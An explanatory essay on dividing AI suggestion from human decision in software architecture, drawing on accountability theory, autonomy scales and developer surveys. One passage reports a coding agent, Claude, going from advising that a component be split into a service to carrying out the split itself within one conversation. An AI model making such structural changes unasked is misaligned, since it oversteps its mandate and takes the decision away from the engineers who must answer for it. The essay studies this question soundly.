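# The division between AI suggestion and human decision in software architecture, and the accountability reasons engineers give for it

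## Architecture decisions, AI assistants and what it means to answer for a design

Software architecture is the large-scale structure of a software system, including what each part does and how the parts connect. Software engineers now use AI to propose, compare and write up such structures. In the past two years they have also gained coding agents, AI tools that edit code and run commands over many steps and can therefore change a system's structure themselves. Many engineers still hold that a person should choose the structure, because somebody has to answer for it. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports strong consensus among 22 practitioners and researchers at a July 2026 conference that architecture decisions, and accountability for them, remain human. "It should never be 'the AI did it'," one participant said. The participants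 already cared about architecture, and most of those who gave their occupation worked in academia, so their responses are better evidence of what the position is than of how widely it is held.

### What makes a decision architectural

An architecture decision is a choice about a system's structure that is hard to reverse, such as how to split the system into parts. Most design choices are not architectural by this test, which is the usual one. Grady Booch, in *Handbook of Software Architecture*, describes architecture as the significant design decisions, "where significant is measured by the cost of change".

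That test leaves a good deal to judgement. The programmer Martin Fowler, in *Software Architecture Guide*, recounts an email exchange with the computer scientist Ralph Johnson, who denied that there was any objective way to pick out the fundamental parts of a system and concluded that architecture is "about the important stuff. Whatever that is". Olaf Zimmermann, an architecture consultant writing as ZIO (2020), in *Architectural Significance Criteria and Some Core Decisions Required*, offers something more usable. An issue gains significance if it

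- carries high business value or risk;
- concerns an especially important stakeholder, such as an outside auditor;
- demands performance or similar qualities well beyond what the system already delivers;
- involves outside dependencies that the team cannot control;
- affects many parts of the system at once;
- is new to the team;
- caused trouble on an earlier project.

The name of a Java class (a unit of code) scores low because no outsider sees it and a programmer can change it in seconds. A legal duty to keep data for ten years scores high because breaking it brings fines and meeting it may require a different database. Zimmermann allows a minute or two per issue and does not present the result as a measurement. So before a rule can reserve architecture decisions for people, a person or tool has to recognise that a decision is architectural.

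### Trade-offs in an online shop

A hypothetical online shop runs its catalogue, orders and payments as one program. Its engineers are considering moving payments into a separate service, a program that the rest of the shop would call over the network. All the figures here are invented. Fourteen engineers work on the shop, three of them on payments. Confirming an order takes 400 milliseconds today and would take 460 with the extra network call. The split would take 24 engineer-weeks. Undoing it within a fortnight would take two more engineer-weeks, but undoing it after a year would take 40, because the refund and accounting software would by then rely on the new service.

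Either version of the shop would sell the same goods and take the same cards. They would differ in their quality attributes, the properties by which people judge a design, such as speed, security, cost or ease of change. InformIT's textbook chapter *Understanding Quality Attributes in Software Architecture* defines a quality attribute as a "measurable or testable property of a system" that indicates how well the system meets its stakeholders' needs. The chapter notes that teams often replace a system that does its job correctly because it is slow or hard to maintain, or because it has been hacked. arc42's *SEI Quality Model* quotes a later edition of the textbook, which separates attributes of the running system, such as availability, from attributes of its development, such as how easily engineers can modify it. There is no agreed list of attributes; the textbook has ten, while the international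 standard from ISO/IEC (2023) has nine characteristics, each with subdivisions.

A trade-off is a choice that improves one quality attribute at the expense of another. Kazman, Klein and colleagues (1998), in *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method*, built a review procedure around the observation that these attributes interact. In the shop, the split would make change easier, because the three payments engineers could release their work without waiting for the other eleven, but it would reduce speed and reliability. Fowler, in *Microservices and the First Law of Distributed Objects*, calls distribution "a complexity booster", since engineers must decide what happens when a remote call fails. Suppose the payment service charges a card and its reply gets lost. Should the shop charge again, cancel the order or wait? It already faces that problem with its card provider, and the split would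 add a second place for it to happen. Fowler also warns, in *Microservice Premium*, that separate services can slow development considerably and are worthwhile only in systems complex enough to need them. Whether a shop with fourteen engineers has such a system is arguable. Engineers can't calculate whether quicker releases are worth an extra 60 milliseconds and a new way to fail, because that depends on what the shop cares about.

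Engineers write such choices down in an architecture decision record (ADR), a short document that they usually keep with the code. Michael Nygard coined the term in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). His format has five parts:

- a title;
- the context, meaning the pressures on the decision, in neutral language;
- the decision itself, in sentences that begin "We will";
- a status, such as proposed, accepted or superseded;
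- the consequences, including the bad ones.

Nygard worried that a newcomer who finds an old decision without its reasons can only accept or change it blindly. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a newer guide on Fowler's website, adds to the record the serious alternatives with their pros and cons, the team's level of confidence, and any changes that should make the team reconsider. Teams replace an accepted record with a new one rather than editing it. The shop's ADR would list the 60 milliseconds and the lost replies under consequences, and "keep payments where they are" among the alternatives. AI tools now draft ADRs too, so a tidy set of reasons is no longer good evidence that a person did the reasoning.

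### Who makes these decisions

The person who settles the payments question probably doesn't have the title of architect. For *Hidden or Formal Architects*, Borowa, Nowak and Nowak (2026) surveyed 54 people at different companies and interviewed seven of them. In 38 of the 54 teams, nobody held a formal architect's role, and only two respondents had the title. Teams often discussed a decision together, but a senior developer, a specialist in the matter or a technical lead tended to have the final say. Although only 16 respondents had a formal architect on the team, 21 reported that an architect frequently or always took part in decisions. Borowa and colleagues infer that some teams have informal architects, whom colleagues treat as the architect although nobody appointed them.

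Borowa and colleagues recruited at two career fairs in Warsaw and on social media, and most of their respondents were in Poland or elsewhere in Europe. In an earlier survey by Demir and colleagues, only five of 101 respondents had no architect on their project, but that survey recruited from online communities devoted to architecture. Borowa and colleagues attribute the gap to recruitment, which seems right, so neither figure is much use as a rate for the industry. There is stronger evidence that engineers without the architect title make these decisions in many companies. *Software Architecture Decision-Making Practices and Challenges* (2016), an interview study, covered several companies that employed no designated architects, where software engineers made the decisions.

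In the questionnaire, respondents with more than ten years' experience reported having the final say more often than they reported taking part in the decision. One interviewee described such people as having mainly "a representative function", with the work delegated to experienced colleagues below them. So some teams already had one person work out a design and another approve it before AI did any of the design work.

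### What the AI does

An AI design assistant is any AI tool that engineers use to propose, compare, document or criticise designs. In its simplest form, it is a chat window where the shop's lead developer describes the system and asks for options. The assistant lists three with their drawbacks, and a person makes any changes to the shop's system. Participants in the discussion run by van Heesch and colleagues used AI this way to explore alternatives. They also used it to write ADRs, look for security threats and reconstruct the missing documentation of old systems.

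A coding agent goes further. In the usual workflow, which Farrag and Saber (2026) describe in *Where Accountability Lives*, someone assigns the agent an issue. The agent creates a branch (a separate line of work on the code), writes its changes there, commits (saves) them under its own name and opens a pull request, which asks for the changes to go into the main version. A developer reads, approves and merges the changes.

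The issue can be structural. A participant in van Heesch and colleagues' session had been discussing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, whether a component should become a separate service. Claude agreed that it should, and then carried out the separation itself. "The damn thing went and split the whole thing," the participant said. This is one person's account, and it doesn't say how large the component was or whether the split held up. But the decision was nearly the same as the shop's, and Claude went from advising to acting within a single conversation.

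### Accountability, liability and cause

Engineers use the word "accountable" loosely. The definition that fits best comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

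At the shop, the actor is the lead developer and the forum might be the head of engineering, or a meeting called after an outage. The head of engineering can ask why payments was not left where it was, and can find the answer poor. The consequences need not be formal. Bovens counts fines and dismissals, but also damage to a reputation or a forum's use of a veto to block the decision. Consequences must be possible, however, because without them the actor is only supplying information. Bovens does not count transparency as accountability either, because openness does not necessarily bring scrutiny by a particular forum. An ADR that anyone may read therefore does not make anyone answer for the decision it explains if nobody has the standing to question it.

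Bovens had European officials in mind, and his definition fits software imperfectly. Farrag and Saber apply it to coding agents. On the actor's side, they can trace who had permission to act, who acted and who had to check from the records of a code repository, but they cannot find the forum to which the actor answers. In a team with an informal architect, even the people involved may not know who could call whom to account.

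Surveys of engineers measure how responsible people feel, which is different from whether they have to answer to anyone. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft how responsible they felt for the outcome of a task. People can feel responsible for work that nobody will ask them about, or face hard questions over work they barely thought of as theirs. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, makes a related distinction between accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official, and accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that lets a forum hold the official to account. An engineer can say "I'm accountable for this design" whether or not such a forum exists.

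Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of harm. Queensborough Community College's *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values* notes that under strict liability a person or company must pay damages even if nobody has shown a wrongful act, as often happens with harmful products. If the new service charges customers twice, the company that owns the shop may owe them compensation while the lead developer pays nothing. Participants in the July 2026 discussion also raised the idea that AI vendors might one day compensate for damage, on the model of self-driving cars. That would change who pays, but the lead developer would still have to explain the decision to the head of engineering.

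Causing an outcome is also different from being accountable for it, although the concept of moral responsibility is intertwined with all of these, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes. An agent may have caused the double charge by writing the faulty line, but the developer who approved the line must still justify that approval. Accountability does not require harm, since the head of engineering can question a split that works well. Treating cause and accountability as the same thing is a known problem. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits a 1996 warning by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed "computer as scapegoat", the habit of blaming computers as if they were moral actors, among four barriers to accountability.

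### Five levels of autonomy

"The AI helped" can mean anything from listing options to finishing a migration, so a scale of AI involvement is useful. Choudhuri and colleagues adapted one from Endsley and Kiris's 1995 work on automation and used it to sort developers' survey answers. In their version, suggestion is a separate role only at L2. From L3 upwards, the work the AI produces is itself the proposal.

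| Level | Who suggests | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, none | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| L2, decision support | AI | Engineer | Engineer |
| *Action boundary* | | | |
| L3, consensual | AI | Engineer, whose sign-off is required | AI and engineer |
| *Decision boundary* | | | |
| L4, monitored | AI | AI, unless the engineer vetoes | AI |
| L5, full automation | AI | AI | AI |

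AI moves from advising to producing work at the action boundary, between L2 and L3, but a person must still approve that work. After the decision boundary, between L3 and L4, a person can veto the work but no longer has to approve it.

For the shop's payments, at L1 three engineers work out the design at a whiteboard and write the new service by hand. At L2 the assistant sets out the options and may point out the problem of lost replies, but the lead developer chooses and the engineers write the code. At L3 an agent builds the separate service on a branch and drafts an ADR with the status "proposed", and customers' payments keep running through the old program until the lead developer accepts the change. At L4 the agent decides to separate payments, makes the split and deploys it, while the lead developer is notified and can stop it. At L5 nobody needs to review the change, and the team may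 first hear of the new service when it breaks.

Each level describes a single task, so levels can vary within a project. The lead developer might let an agent write the ADR at L3 but keep the choice it records at L2. Choudhuri and colleagues preferred a single scale to a scheme that rates information gathering, analysis, decision and action separately, because a single scale lets them compare very different kinds of work. For architecture, however, a single scale doesn't show who compared the options. An engineer who compared them personally and one who read the AI's comparison are both at L2, provided that each made the choice and did the work.

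L4 also suits some kinds of work better than others. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", argues that loops describe decision systems badly because the results of an action don't flow back to the supervisor, as they do with robots. In the shop, the results do come back, but slowly. A veto in the first fortnight takes two engineer-weeks. When the trouble with refunds shows up in the accounts a year later, the lead developer still has the right to reverse the split, but doing so takes 40 engineer-weeks.

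## Which design tasks engineers hand to AI and which they keep

Engineers hand AI much of the work around a design decision, such as listing options and writing up the result, but most want to make the decision themselves. It is less clear how firm this division is. In the newest survey, from August and September 2026, how much freedom engineers gave AI depended far more on the engineer than on the kind of task.

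### One survey behind three papers

Researchers at Oregon State University and Microsoft emailed a survey to 8,000 Microsoft developers in July 2025 and received 1,193 replies. They excluded 152 incomplete replies, 59 with suspicious patterns such as the same rating throughout, 98 that failed attention checks and 24 from people with no experience of AI tools, which left 860. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) reports how those developers rated their tasks and where they wanted AI support. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses their written answers to identify which AI tools they wanted built.

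The third paper, *You Shall Not Pass!*, is the source of the five-level scale. Its 448 developers appear to be a subset of the 860. The invitations, replies and four exclusions all match, and the researchers then dropped another 412 people who had written nothing substantive in the text boxes, leaving 448. Some of the quoted answers are also identical. The papers differ on small details, such as whether 50 or 40 developers piloted the survey, but two separate surveys would hardly lose exactly the same numbers of people at each step. The three papers' reports that developers want to keep design decisions therefore count as one finding.

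Each developer answered questions about only two or three kinds of work, which kept the survey short. Of the 860 developers, 548 answered about design and planning, which covered system design, requirements engineering (working out what a system has to do) and project planning. System design is the closest of these to architecture, though it presumably includes smaller choices too.

### Why system design ranked low for AI

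Developers rated each task on four five-point scales: value (how much the task matters to the project or to their own goals), identity (how well it fits their interests and their sense of themselves as professionals), accountability (how responsible they feel for the outcome), and demand (how much mental effort it takes). The table shows the percentage who chose one of the top two points on each scale for system design and four other tasks.

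| Task | Value | Identity | Accountability | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 98.0 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 77.1 |
| System design | 97.9 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| Testing | 96.9 | 59.0 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Requirements engineering | 95.8 | 66.5 | 74.7 | 88.8 |
| Documentation | 85.4 | 31.4 | 68.8 | 79.3 |

Of the 20 tasks surveyed, system design ranked first for demand, second for value and third for both identity and accountability, and very few respondents considered it a chore.

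Choudhuri and colleagues mapped all 20 tasks by how open developers were to AI support and how often they already used it, dividing both axes at the average. System design, requirements engineering and project planning fell below average on both. The researchers labelled this quadrant "De-prioritize" because they expected further investment in tools to bring lower returns there. Because the map compares each task with the average, some tasks would fall below it even if developers wanted AI support for every task.

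The four ratings alone can't explain system design's low placing. Coding scored higher than system design on value, identity and accountability, yet developers used AI heavily for coding and wanted more of it. *AI Where It Matters* draws on the written answers to attribute the low placing to gaps in AI's abilities and its poor grasp of context. One developer complained that AI's designs "bias toward old known solutions". But *To Copilot and Beyond*, based on the same survey, concludes that developers' limits on AI did not reflect its capability, because they set limits even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle.

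If system design ranked low because the AI tools of mid-2025 were bad at it, the map is probably out of date by now. Better models would change it much less if the reason was that developers wanted to own the work. A single survey can't settle which explanation is right, and the same developers may well have had both reasons.

A below-average wish for AI still left room for a good deal of delegation. Of the 548 developers who answered about design and planning, 223 wrote something substantive. Three AI models sorted these answers into themes that two researchers had checked, and one answer could count towards several themes. The developers wanted AI to

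- break an agreed design into tasks and draft a schedule (30.5%);
- generate alternative designs and compare them (27.8%);
- look for gaps, hidden dependencies and risks in a proposed design (20.6%);
- recover the reasons behind past decisions (19.7%);
- turn notes and sketches into design documents and diagrams (15.2%).

Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "bounded delegation" for this pattern, in which developers hand AI the work around a decision and keep the judgement and the craft. One Microsoft developer said, "The end decision and plan should be my responsibility." For the shop's payments, an AI design assistant could find out why payments ended up in the main program, set out the alternatives, look for weaknesses in the split and turn the chosen design into tasks, but the lead developer would still choose the design.

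### How much autonomy developers would accept

Choudhuri and colleagues combined the answers to two open questions in the survey to gauge the most autonomy a developer would let AI have on a given task. The first question was where developers wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years. The second was what they did not want AI to handle, and why.

They drew up lists of telltale phrases and a fixed series of tests, ordered from the least autonomy to the most. Each answer took the level of the first test it met. A flat refusal of AI, for instance, put the task at L1. If the shop's lead developer had written that AI could draft the design of the payment service but that nothing should go in without sign-off, that answer would count as L3.

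Three AI models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, applied the rules separately, and a level counted if two of them agreed on it. Two researchers then recoded the answers of 67 developers by hand and got almost the same levels (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the researchers and models applied the rules consistently, but a sentence or two in a text box may not capture what a developer would accept in practice.

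The method also tends to assign low levels. The second question gives everybody a chance to name something AI should not do, and the tests check for refusals first. About 8% of answers fell between two levels, for instance when a developer wanted AI to act but mentioned neither approval nor a veto. The researchers counted these at the lower level in the overall percentages.

Across 1,535 answers, each about one task, the median ceiling on AI autonomy was L3, which still requires a person's approval. The ceiling was L3 or lower in 74% of answers. In the other 26%, the AI could make the decision: 10% set the ceiling at L4, which keeps a human veto, and 16% at L5, which does not.

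For design and planning, the median level of AI involvement developers wanted was L2, at which AI only makes suggestions. The median was one level higher for development, quality work and infrastructure, and the typical developer would let AI write code for approval. One developer wrote that AI "can support but shouldn't lead" in design, because misalignment at this stage "can derail entire projects". The only other category with a median this low was mentoring, communication, learning, research and documentation.

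In a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual developers, the odds of accepting L3 or above were 0.42 times as high for design and planning as for development. A developer with a 60% chance of accepting L3 or above for a development task (odds of 1.5) would therefore have about a 39% chance for a design task (odds of 0.63). The gap was about as wide for the decision boundary alone, with an odds ratio of 0.40. The difference is substantial, but plenty of developers would still accept AI-drafted designs.

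The figures cover the whole category, including project planning, so they don't measure architecture specifically. They also come only from Microsoft, which promotes AI heavily. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that reluctance to use AI for these tasks is probably greater at other companies. This is plausible, but we can't tell from Microsoft's developers how much greater it would be at a company like the shop. I worry more about the 412 people who were left out because they gave no written answer. They were nearly half of the valid sample, and the people who did write may hold stronger views.

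### What developers kept when researchers watched them

Survey answers may differ from what people do. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, a study independent of the Microsoft survey, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work with coding agents for 45 minutes each and interviewed them afterwards. All 13 had at least three years' professional experience. The study ran from August to October 2025.

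Two of the 13 spent the session debugging. The other 11 controlled the design of what they were building. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan that the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

Three developers, all working outside their own field, let the agent lead the implementation and did not necessarily read its code, though they watched its decisions and tested the results. One of them, who was building a login system, also had the agent draft the plan but always reviewed it, considering it the part worth checking closely.

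Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers. Without being asked about control, 50 of them mentioned driving the architectural requirements and design themselves. The other 49 may have left the design to the agent or just not mentioned it. The researchers recruited respondents through their activity on AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the sample leaned towards enthusiasts. The 50 responses are more telling because enthusiasts are likely to be inclined to hand work over.

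The enthusiasts disagreed, however, about whether agents were suitable for high-level planning. Thirteen thought they were and 23 thought they were not, according to the study's figures as given in *Pros Don't Vibe, They Control*, a blog summary. Some used agents to brainstorm about architecture, while one wrote, "I never trust LLMs for systematic issues," referring to the large language models behind these tools.

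Most of the observed tasks were also small, such as a card game, a login system or a new interface with its tests. Few would be as hard to reverse as the payments split. The sessions show that experienced developers keep control of design even in everyday work, but not how they use agents for decisions that will affect a company for years.

### What the focus group handed over and kept

In July 2026, van Heesch and colleagues ran a 90-minute discussion specifically about software architecture at EuroPLoP, a conference on software patterns in Irsee, Germany. Of the 22 participants, 18 filled in a questionnaire. Twelve of those held academic posts and six worked in industry. Their median experience was 14 years in software development but only five in architecture. Only one rated themselves an expert in architecture, and four rated themselves proficient. Six called themselves novices with AI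 tools.

Participants gave AI many tasks that either prepare for a decision or record one. Writing architecture decision records (ADRs) was among the most common and least controversial uses. Participants also used AI to explore alternatives, look for security threats, draw architecture diagrams, try out technologies that were new to them and build prototypes. One participant thought structured analysis suited AI especially well because it is so systematic.

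The engineers kept the overall architecture for themselves, which one participant described as how to divide responsibilities among components and organise them. They also made the first decisions about a new system themselves and wrote the rules that AI tools must follow. Some of their reasons were practical. One participant built the first one or two features by hand because teaching an agent the desired style from an empty project took too long.

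Participants disagreed about whether to hand AI the work surrounding the decision. Some deliberately kept tasks that AI could do, because they feared losing the skill or enjoyed the work. Another asked, "Why would I do something that the thing can do itself?" The group never resolved this. Participants could agree that a person should choose the architecture and still disagree about whether that person should first compare the options themselves.

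They did agree that how closely an engineer checks AI's work should depend on a decision's criticality, meaning its uncertainty combined with the effort needed to change it later. If both are low, an engineer can accept a plausible proposal without fully understanding it. Both are high for the payments split, since nobody knows whether quicker releases will justify the slower orders, and undoing the split after a year would take 40 engineer-weeks. Both are low for the layout of an internal sales report. By this test, the lead developer would study the payments proposal closely and could accept the report layout with little checking.

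The format of the discussion may have inflated the consensus. One of the six parts of the discussion guide was headed "Tasks that remain fundamentally human", which presupposes that such tasks exist. Nineteen of the 22 participants spoke, and they heard each other's answers, which tends to make agreement look stronger than it would if people answered separately. Van Heesch and colleagues present the result as a report of the discussion, not as a formal study.

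### Differences between engineers

The most recent evidence fits this pattern less well. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 current users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked how much autonomy people actually gave their agents in 11 activities, whereas the Microsoft survey had covered what developers would accept. Answers ran from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work), with 4 or 5 counted as high autonomy.

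Fifty-three percent of respondents gave AI high autonomy in testing, and 51% did so in documentation. The lowest shares were for security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%). Architecture, which was a separate activity from planning, was between 39% and 51%. That share is high given that the focus group wanted humans to keep control of architecture.

Opinions also spanned the whole scale for every activity. Even in planning, 13% let the agent work independently, and even in testing, 12% supervised it closely.

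Wu and colleagues then measured where the variation in ratings came from. Their model treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, the developer's general tendency to give agents freedom, the activity's general tendency to receive it, and a remainder. If developers across the profession agreed on how much freedom agents should have in each activity, the activity would account for most of the variation. Nearly everyone would give agents more freedom with tests than with architecture.

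Differences between activities explained 2.1% of the variance (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 4.8%), while differences between developers explained 27.6% (22.7% to 32.7%). These percentages exaggerate the contrast because variance is in squared units. The standard deviation between developers was about 3.6 times that between activities. A second model, which did not assume that the steps on the scale were evenly spaced, gave almost the same split.

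The remaining 70.3% includes differences in what people are strict about, since some are relaxed about architecture but strict about tests and others are the reverse. It also includes differences between projects and noise in how people pick a number from 1 to 5. The model can't separate these because each developer gave only one rating per activity. Many developers could have a firm line of their own that falls in a different place from their colleagues'.

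The tools may be part of the cause. Wu and colleagues point out that the permission settings in many agents cover an entire session or project and don't distinguish between testing, design and other work. A developer who relaxes the settings to get tests written may leave them relaxed when moving on to structural work.

The scale also doesn't measure who makes the decision. Suppose the shop's lead developer decides to split off payments, writes a detailed plan, and lets an agent carry it out unsupervised. That could earn a 5 for architecture. A developer who lets the agent decide whether to split off payments at all could get the same score. The architecture figure therefore can't show that two-fifths or more of these respondents let AI choose their architecture.

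The sample also differs from Microsoft's. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, mostly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and removed 251 for finishing too quickly. Only 52.7% of respondents reported working as software developers or engineers. The survey excluded people who had tried agents and given them up. Comparing the two surveys can't show whether engineers handed more design work to AI between 2025 and 2026, because the respondents, the question and the scale all changed.

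Still, the Microsoft data show a similar pattern. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, the type of work, the four task ratings and the developers' experience and attitudes together explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers would accept from AI. Accounting for differences between individual developers raised that to 49%. Some of the increase is probably due to the method, because the researchers often split one person's written answer into several tasks. But two unrelated surveys, with different questions, both found large differences between people that the type of work does not explain.

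Engineers seem to rank tasks similarly by how readily they hand them to AI, but they share no cut-off between what they hand over and what they keep. Planning ranks near the bottom and testing near the top in both surveys, and the developers whom Huang and colleagues watched kept tighter control of their plans than of their code. Engineers who agree that design deserves more human control than testing can still disagree about how much control either one needs.

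The focus group's idea of criticality might explain some of this. "Architecture" covers both a split that would take 40 engineer-weeks to undo and a change that can be reversed in a morning. Two engineers with the same rule would give different ratings because they had different decisions in mind. Nobody has tested this. A survey that did so would have to ask about particular decisions, including how uncertain they were and how much work they would take to reverse.

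In the meantime, Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on what agents may do and not leave it to individual habit. The shop has good reason to follow this advice, because one of its payments engineers might ask an assistant for options and take them to the lead developer, while another lets an agent start moving the refund code. Without an agreement, how much say a person has in the split could depend on which engineer picks up the task.

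## The argument that whoever answers for a design must decide it

Engineers draw the line between AI suggestion and human decision in different places, but many defend it by saying that somebody will have to answer for the design.

1. Somebody must answer for a design.
2. An AI can't, because it can't explain itself before a forum (the person or body that asks the questions) or bear consequences.
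3. A person can fairly answer only for what they chose or understood.
4. So a person must choose the design.

No engineer in the Microsoft survey or the July 2026 focus group set out the argument this way. Its steps come from short remarks by different people, some of whom might reject the others' remarks. The argument is also incomplete, because if understanding a design is enough to answer for it, a person could let the AI choose the design and then study it until they understood it. The conclusion follows only if people cannot fairly answer for anything they did not choose themselves, which is a much stronger claim.

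### The reason in engineers' own words

In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri and colleagues quote a Microsoft developer who did not want AI to make the final decision on a design because "this is the part that people should be accountable for". Another developer wrote that critical trade-offs need "accountability that only experienced engineers can provide". In a focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues, a participant speaking as a lawyer said, "I need one human who is accountable and who I can punish."

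A developer quoted in *AI Where It Matters*, by Choudhuri and colleagues, wanted the AI to explain its actions because "I feel accountable for what the AI has done." Another developer said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

The focus group participant who said it should never be "the AI did it" gave the fullest version of the accountability argument. This engineer would let AI do the practical work but still take responsibility, "because it was my task to check it, validate it", and would explain to a forum why the result went live. The engineer kept the checking and the decision to release, but did not mention having to choose the design.

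Others outside these two groups share the view. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers for *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, whose subtitle gives one version of it: "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". The managers also worked at Microsoft but were a separate sample from the developers. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) asked 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank how code review would change over five years. The questionnaire was not specifically about AI, but many respondents brought it up. Several expected people to keep reviewing AI-written code so that somebody would be responsible for it, and one mentioned avoiding lawsuits.

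### Whether a person must answer, and whether an AI could

The lawyer demands more than accountability requires. Under Bovens's definition, the consequences can be as mild as a damaged reputation, and a team can answer for a decision together.

Legal responsibility for compensation doesn't depend on which engineer made the decision. According to *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025), courts and tribunals generally hold organisations responsible for what their computer systems do, whether a person or a machine made the error. Its example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot. The online shop still needs a named engineer to find out why splitting off payments looked right at the time and whether somebody was careless.

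An AI design assistant can give reasons for a design it proposes, and they may be better organised than the lead developer's, so the claim that an AI can't explain itself is too strong. But those reasons may not be what produced the proposal, and asking again may produce different ones. The claim that an AI can't bear consequences is safer. The head of engineering can't reprimand the assistant or pass it over for promotion in any way that matters to it. The company can cancel its subscription, but the vendor bears that consequence.

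An AI is also a poor forum. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) compares how engineers respond to reviews by colleagues and by large language models. The whole team shared some of the accountability for code that colleagues reviewed, but when a model did the review, accountability became individual and engineers answered only to "their own professional standards". If the lead developer asks an AI to criticise the payments split instead of asking the three payments engineers, the criticism may be sharper, but the lead developer won't have to answer to anyone afterwards.

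### Answering for work that other people decided

The head of engineering may never have compared the options for payments, but will still have to explain the split to the shop's directors if it goes badly. A company that buys software from a contractor answers to its customers for designs it has never looked at. These arrangements are ordinary, and most management would be unfair if people could fairly answer only for their own choices.

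Participants in the focus group mostly thought of AI as a junior colleague or a subcontractor. "It's the same as if you have outsourced software," one said. On this view, an engineer can answer for an AI's design as a client answers for a contractor's. The client doesn't decide the design but can find out what it would mean for the business, have someone check it, and refuse it. A client who couldn't refuse the design could only describe what happened, and one who didn't understand it could only report that somebody had recommended it.

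The comparison is incomplete, though, because a contractor answers to the client. When the directors ask the head of engineering an awkward question about the design, the head of engineering can put it to the contractor's architect, who has a contract and a reputation to lose. When an AI produced the design, there is no such person to ask. Someone can still answer for a design without having decided it, but an engineer probably has to understand an AI's design better than a client has to understand a contractor's.

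How much understanding is enough depends on what could go wrong. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a model that accidentally writes an expression dividing one by zero. The developer skims the change and approves it, the program fails, and a student can't enrol. Camargo argues that the model still wrote the expression, whoever reviewed it, and that responsibility for the failure is a separate question. In this case the developer is responsible, despite never choosing to divide by zero, because they could have caught the mistake by reading the line properly.

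The payments split is a harder case because it makes releases quicker but orders slower, and careful reading can't settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile. To defend the split, the lead developer has to weigh the two effects and judge which matters more, which is most of what deciding involves. By contrast, an engineer can answer for how the new service handles lost replies by testing it, whoever designed it. The accountability argument is therefore much stronger for trade-offs than for design work in general.

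One focus group participant said that someone can be responsible for a component without knowing how it works inside, "if it's contained, and I can measure and see what are the properties". By this standard, the lead developer could leave the inside of the payment service to a coding agent and monitor it from outside by tracking how long orders take to confirm, how often the service charges someone twice and whether refunds match the accounts. Engineers already do much the same with databases they didn't write.

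This works for properties that someone has thought to measure. Ease of change is hard to measure until someone tries to change something, and the trouble with refunds might take a year to appear. This approach also doesn't help with the split. The payment service is "contained" only if someone has drawn its boundary in a sensible place, and drawing that boundary is the architecture decision.

Another participant worried that architects who are given a working solution by an AI won't see the alternatives, but did not consider this a failure of accountability: "I've submitted a proper solution, I'm just not brilliant anymore." That answer may satisfy someone who asks only whether the design works, but it would not satisfy a head of engineering who asks why payments didn't stay where they were.

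The timing of accountability also matters. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people reason more carefully and self-critically when they know before deciding that they will have to justify their decision. People who have to answer only once the result is known tend to defend it. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that at L4, where the engineer can veto a change but doesn't have to approve it, engineers end up answering after a failure instead of before the change. This is a good reason to involve the lead developer before the agent splits off payments, but it doesn't show that the lead developer must come up with the split.

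### The responsibility gap

Long before coding agents existed, philosophers were discussing machines whose actions nobody could fairly answer for. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operator is therefore responsible while the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is solely to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame. The operating manual gives the operator control by explaining what the machine will do, although for a candle this is common knowledge.

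This rule fails for machines that learn, because nobody can write such a manual. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, who misses an important meeting as a result. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias argues that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

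Matthias thinks that sometimes nobody has to answer for a failure. If a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society blames nobody and shares the cost. But that accident would be bad luck under known conditions, and an online shop would find it hard to say the same of a payments design that failed when it could have examined the design first.

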